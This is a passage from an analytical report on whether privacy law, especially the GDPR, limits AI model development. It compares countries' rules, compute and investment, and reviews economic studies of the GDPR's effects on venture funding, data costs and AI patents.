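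Money is also part of the problem. Chan told Congress that Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Companies that want American chips have a reason to complain about export controls, so their statements deserve some caution. They also don't all agree, and Tang Jie of Z.ai calls China's fragmented data a leading bottleneck (see the section on government-held data).

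### How far apart the best models are

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The gap may have narrowed in 2026. From January to May, the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI.

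The results of the latest comparisons depend on the month. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released only a month earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model a score of 55. By early December, after American developers had released stronger models, it was 11 to 12 points behind the best of them, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months.

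Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concludes instead that the gap "has effectively closed". According to Business Today (2026), Stanford found that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Stanford used Arena scores, which are based on people's votes for the better of two chatbots' answers. Top models score around 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Voters mostly judge short answers, and they may not notice a difference that would matter in a week of programming.

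Harder tests show a larger gap. In July 2026, British and American government institutes published a joint test of how well Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. One benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) requires a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

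Judging by all these measures, the American lead in late 2026 is probably about half a year in general ability and more in some difficult skills. That is a strong result for Chinese developers, who have a seventh of America's compute. Good engineering, distillation and access to much the same public text could all have contributed.

### When rare data may become the limit

Epoch AI's estimates for four models from the second half of 2025 show that compute doesn't fully explain which models are best. Training compute is in trillions of trillions of operations, and all the estimates are uncertain, especially the first three.

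| Model | Developer | Training compute | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 66 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | 15 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | 4.2 | 145 |

Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking but scored only two points higher, and the margins of error overlap. GPT-5 did better than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. This may be partly because the index combines tests on which most good models score well. But the developers must also have differed in how well they used their compute, including in their choice of training data.

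The scaling law also suggests that data will matter more as compute grows. In the example with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the penalties for size and data are both about 0.084. If the developer gets seven times the compute and uses all of it on a larger model, the size penalty falls to about 0.043. The data penalty doesn't change, so it accounts for two-thirds of the loss the developer could still remove. Extra compute helps less and less unless the developer also finds more or better data.

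People who expect data to become the limit usually mean high-quality data that few people can produce, such as a tax lawyer's marked-up contract or a chemist's notes on why a reaction failed. Developers are already paying heavily for it. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on practice environments for reinforcement learning. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade training tasks, said a month later that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day.

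If this kind of data becomes the limit, a strict lawful-basis rule would affect little of what professionals write under contract. It would matter more in medicine, where a European developer could hire a radiologist to explain how to read a scan but would still need a legal ground to use the scan.

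## What comparing countries can show

If rules on personal data seriously held developers back, countries with looser rules should have better developers. The United States has no general lawful-basis rule and leads the field, while the EU has the GDPR and very few notable models. But this gap may partly reflect the United States' far greater money and computing power, and the pattern weakens when more countries are compared.

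| | Personal data | Copying text for training | Private AI investment | AI compute | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | no general lawful-basis rule | fair use, still before the courts | $285.9 billion (2025) | about 72% of the world's | 50 |
| China | PIPL, with an allowance for published information | no mining exception, but lenient rulings | $12.4 billion (2025) | about 10% | 30 |
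| EU | GDPR | allowed unless the owner opts out | $12.8 billion, start-ups only (2024) | about a seventeenth of America's | 1 (France) |
| UK | near-copy of the GDPR | exception for non-commercial research only | $4.5 billion (2024) | part of the remaining 18% | 1 |
| Japan | no list of lawful bases | broad exception, no opt-out | about $1 billion (2024) | part of the remaining 18% | none listed |

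The investment figures are only roughly comparable. The American total comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Chinese total and the American and Chinese model counts come from the same report, as cited by The Next Web (2026). The British and Japanese totals come from the previous year's edition. The EU figure comes from Mariniello's *The EU's digital deregulation push* and covers only what start-ups raised in 2024, when American start-ups raised $80.8 billion. Stanford counts money that investors put into companies, not government funds or most of what large companies spend on their own AI.

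The compute shares for the United States and China are Epoch AI's estimates, and the European ratio comes from *AI power play*, a 2026 Euronews article by Batista Cabanas and Heinz.

The five jurisdictions rank differently by how loose their rules are than by how many models they have. China comes second in models, although its rules are stricter on paper than America's. Japan has the loosest copyright rule and no model on the list. *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, by Data Party THU, is the source for the remaining model counts. It also lists five models for South Korea, whose privacy law is built around consent. That is more than the EU, the UK and Japan have together. Compute predicts the top of the model ranking much better than the looseness of the rules does.

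Counting models by country also hides who did the work. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, under the UK's version of the GDPR. Stanford counts 12 notable models from Google in 2025 but only one from the UK, so it must credit nearly all of Google's models to other countries, presumably the United States. The GDPR also applies to American developers that serve Europeans, so if it made models worse, some of those would be American models, and a comparison between countries would miss that effect.

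### Japan and Mistral

Japan has both a broad copyright exception and a privacy law with no list of lawful bases. If access to data were the deciding factor, Japan would be one of the best places in the world to build a frontier model.

No Japanese company has built a frontier model. In 2024 the Tokyo company Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-100B, one of the larger Japanese models, on about 2 trillion tokens. Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 in the same year. Japanese law would have allowed Preferred Networks to use far more text, so something else limited it, most likely money and processors. Japan has investors who can afford frontier AI, but the best known, SoftBank, is a partner in the American project Stargate, which plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on data centres in the United States by 2029, according to Stanford HAI.

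Japan's case shows that permissive rules are not enough to produce a frontier developer. It is weaker evidence of how much they help, because foreign companies can use the copyright exception too. An American developer that trained in Japan would benefit from Japanese law, but its model would still count as American.

Japan's government thinks its privacy law gets in the way of AI. On 10 July 2026 parliament passed amendments that ease the use of personal data for AI development and strengthen safeguards against misuse, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026). They will also bind foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan while selling to them, according to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated*. The main change is a new category, "statistical processing", which IAPP's *Japan's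 APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses* describes as a limited exception to the consent rules. The amendments take effect within two years, so they cannot have influenced any model in the table.

Mistral, by contrast, has operated under the GDPR from the start. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023, five years after the law took effect, and it has trained large models from scratch ever since. The GDPR evidently does not stop a European start-up from doing so.

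Mistral's models have trailed the best American ones, but its smaller resources would explain that even if it had the same data. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia processors. OpenAI used more than thirty times as many for GPT-6 Astra, released nine months later. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, a very large sum for a European start-up, but Anthropic raised $13 billion the same month. Outsiders don't know which pages Mistral leaves out for legal reasons, so they can't say how much better its models would be with them.

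### How economists isolate the effect of a law

Economists use a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of one law from everything else that differs between Europe and America. It compares how much each place changed after the law took effect. Suppose that European start-ups closed 100 funding deals a month before the GDPR and 90 a month after it, while American start-ups went from 200 to 220. The method assumes that without the law European deals would also have grown by 10%, to 110. The estimated effect is therefore a fall of 18%, from 110 to 90, although the actual number fell by only 10%. Lasting differences, such as America's larger pension funds, do not affect the estimate because they were there both before and after.

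The weak point is the assumption that Europe and America would have moved in step without the law, which economists call parallel trends. They can check whether the two moved together before the law, but not whether they would have continued to. Anything else that affected only one side at the same time also ends up in the estimate. In 2018, for example, Britain, then still an EU member and Europe's largest venture capital market, was negotiating its exit, and American companies had just received a large tax cut.

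The comparison group can also change because of the law. If an investor moves money from Berlin to Boston because of the GDPR, the European total falls and the American one rises, so the method counts the move twice. American companies with European customers must also obey the GDPR, which makes the law's effect look smaller than it is. Companies also had two years to prepare between the law's adoption in April 2016 and its start in May 2018, so part of the effect may fall in the "before" period.

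Another problem is that language models have almost no history from before the GDPR. OpenAI published the first GPT model in June 2018, a few weeks after the law took effect. Economists therefore cannot compare European and American frontier training in the years before the law, and the studies below all measure other things.

### Venture investment

The most quoted estimate is that the GDPR cut venture investment in Europe by 26% relative to the United States. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology, initially put the fall at more than 50% in *Venture Capital Invested in EU Technology Firms Has Fallen* (2018). That figure came from the first draft of a study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, which found 18% fewer deals and an average deal about 40% smaller.

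The final version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (*Marketing Science*, 2021), found that the number of monthly deals fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. ITIF now describes this as a 26% fall in venture capital investment since the GDPR, and cites a 2025 paper by Luis Garicano and others instead of the original. But the 26.1% counts deals, not money, and the data stop in April 2019, eleven months after the GDPR took effect. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that the effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six.

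In the study, European and American deals had followed similar paths before 2016. A comparison with countries other than the United States gave a similar result, so the American tax cut is unlikely to explain the fall. The fall was steepest where a data law should hurt most, at about 31% for companies whose business relies more on data and 34% for early-stage deals.

Foreign investors pulled back the most. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to the United States. Deals led by European investors fell by 13%, but that drop could not be distinguished from chance. American investors also more often joined deals led by a European investor, which suggests that they wanted a partner who understood the local rules. A later revision by Jin,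 Leccese and colleagues (2025), which also compares industries that use a lot of data with those that use little, finds a 19.2% relative fall in funding rounds with American investors and no European ones.

These estimated effects can explain only a small part of the transatlantic gap in venture investment. Over the past decade, annual venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. If the GDPR had reduced EU investment by the full 26%, and the reduction had lasted, the EU average without it would have been about 0.27%, which would close about a seventh of the gap.

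Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, point out that investment may simply shift from one country to another. A country with loose rules keeps capital that might have gone to a stricter neighbour, so each country has a reason to loosen its rules even if all would be better off with strict ones. The handicap argument is similar, but concerns training data instead of investment.

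### Data storage and computing

Draghi's claim that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20% also comes from one study. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used a large cloud computing provider's records on tens of thousands of companies from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European companies were storing 26% less data and using 15% less computing than comparable American companies.

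The economists used these changes to estimate how much more expensive data had become. In the latest version of their paper, revised in February 2026, the increase is 22% on average and 28% for software companies. Total production costs rose much less, by 0.6% for software companies and 0.1% for manufacturers, because data storage is a small part of companies' spending. Across the industries studied, the increase in production costs came to €18.1 billion a year.

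Mariniello objects to treating the 20% fall in storage as a sign that the GDPR works badly. The law requires companies to keep only the personal data they need, so the fall is partly what its drafters wanted. A retailer, for example, loses little by deleting ten-year-old delivery addresses.

The study covers ordinary businesses and leaves out multinationals. Its results suggest that the rise in data costs would affect a frontier developer less than most companies, because the rise was smaller for larger companies and for heavy users of computing, and a frontier developer is both. Demirer and colleagues also found that ordinary companies can't easily replace data with computing, so they cut their use of both when data became more expensive. AI developers can partly replace data with computing by generating synthetic text or training a larger model. But the study does not cover effects on innovation,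 and a price increase does not capture what a developer loses when it has to leave out a whole source of data.

### AI patents

*Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) comes closest to measuring AI itself. It counts about 560,000 AI patents filed in the United States by inventors from 48 countries between 2000 and 2019. It dates the GDPR's effect from 2011, when the EU revived its plans for a new data law, on the grounds that inventors adapt before a law takes effect. From then on, EU countries produced 10.8% fewer AI patents a year than the study's method predicted.

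The starting date is a problem because modern deep learning took off in 2012 and American companies led it, so any advantage they gained that way would show up as an effect of the GDPR. In the study's estimates, AI patenting after 2011 rose relative to the rest of the world in EU countries where people are less accepting of hierarchy and fell in those where people are more accepting of it. Yoon and colleagues think that culture shapes how inventors respond to rules, but when the same law seems to help some members and hurt others, something other than the law may be affecting patenting. They left out Japan and South Korea because the French regulator classifies their privacy laws as about as strict as the GDPR, so the study provides no evidence about Japan.

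Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, analyze 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. After the GDPR, EU applications in computer security and cryptography grew by 22.6% and American ones by 47.4%. Among patents with applicants or inventors from several countries, which tend to be more valuable, EU patents grew by 70.9% and American ones by 44.2%. They also estimate that strict regulation explains about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States. Fragmented capital markets and the mix of industries explain far more, much as Bradford argues.

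That 2% is weaker evidence about the GDPR than it sounds, because it is based on an OECD index of product market regulation. The index measures barriers to competition, such as licensing and state ownership, and hardly covers data protection. The GDPR could also have slowed the growth of European patenting even though, as Tomić and Dragičević emphasize, patenting never fell in absolute terms. Their own checks suggest that trends in European and American privacy patents may already have been diverging before 2018.

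AI patents grew by 51% in the UK after Brexit and by 87% in the EU, although the UK had kept almost the same data law. Differences that large can therefore arise for reasons unrelated to data protection.

None of this measures how good a model is. A company can hold hundreds of AI patents without training a language model, and a developer doesn't need any patents to train an excellent one.

### Projects that nobody starts

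A lack of investment could itself be a slow effect of data rules. Suppose the GDPR prevented some European start-ups from getting their first funding in 2018 and 2019, when Jia, Jin and Wagman estimate that first rounds fell by 17.8%. Those companies would have trained engineers, made their founders rich enough to invest in others, and given American investors a reason to open offices in Europe. Five or ten years later, Europe would have fewer companies able to pay for a frontier training run, even if regulators had not removed any training data.

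The economists warn that short disruptions can have lasting effects in a fast-moving industry, but their data end too soon to show one. Mistral's funding is some evidence against a lasting effect in frontier AI. American venture firms led its first three rounds, in 2023 and 2024, which were the kind of deal American investors had withdrawn from in 2018. The GDPR did not keep American money away from European researchers who had a convincing plan for a frontier model.

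Enforcement records also omit projects that founders drop before applying for funding, because no regulator or court is involved. For example, a lawyer might tell a founder in Lisbon that the GDPR's rules on health data make it risky to train a medical chatbot on patient forums, and the founder might build invoicing software instead.

In fields with many small projects, economists can detect such decisions by measuring falls in the number of projects. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that new apps in the Google Play store fell by half after the GDPR, according to Garicano's blog, Silicon Continent. Sukhun Kang and Jennifer Kao found that drug companies with the most research in Europe before the GDPR ran about 18% fewer mid-stage clinical trials after it, according to UCLA Anderson Review's summary of their working paper. Clinical trials depend on health data about identifiable patients,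 so they resemble the Lisbon founder's plan much more than they resemble a web crawl.

There are too few frontier models to do the same for them. Draghi counted three large European models in 2024, and Stanford's list for 2025 has one, from France. A single new company could reverse that fall.

Self-selection is also a less likely explanation for frontier models than for apps. An app costs little to build, so a legal bill of €50,000 can end the project. A frontier model requires billions for processors, and most developers who give up will do so over that cost, before any legal review of the training data. Legal costs should deter developers most from building smaller models in sensitive fields such as medicine, where the data are personal and budgets are modest.
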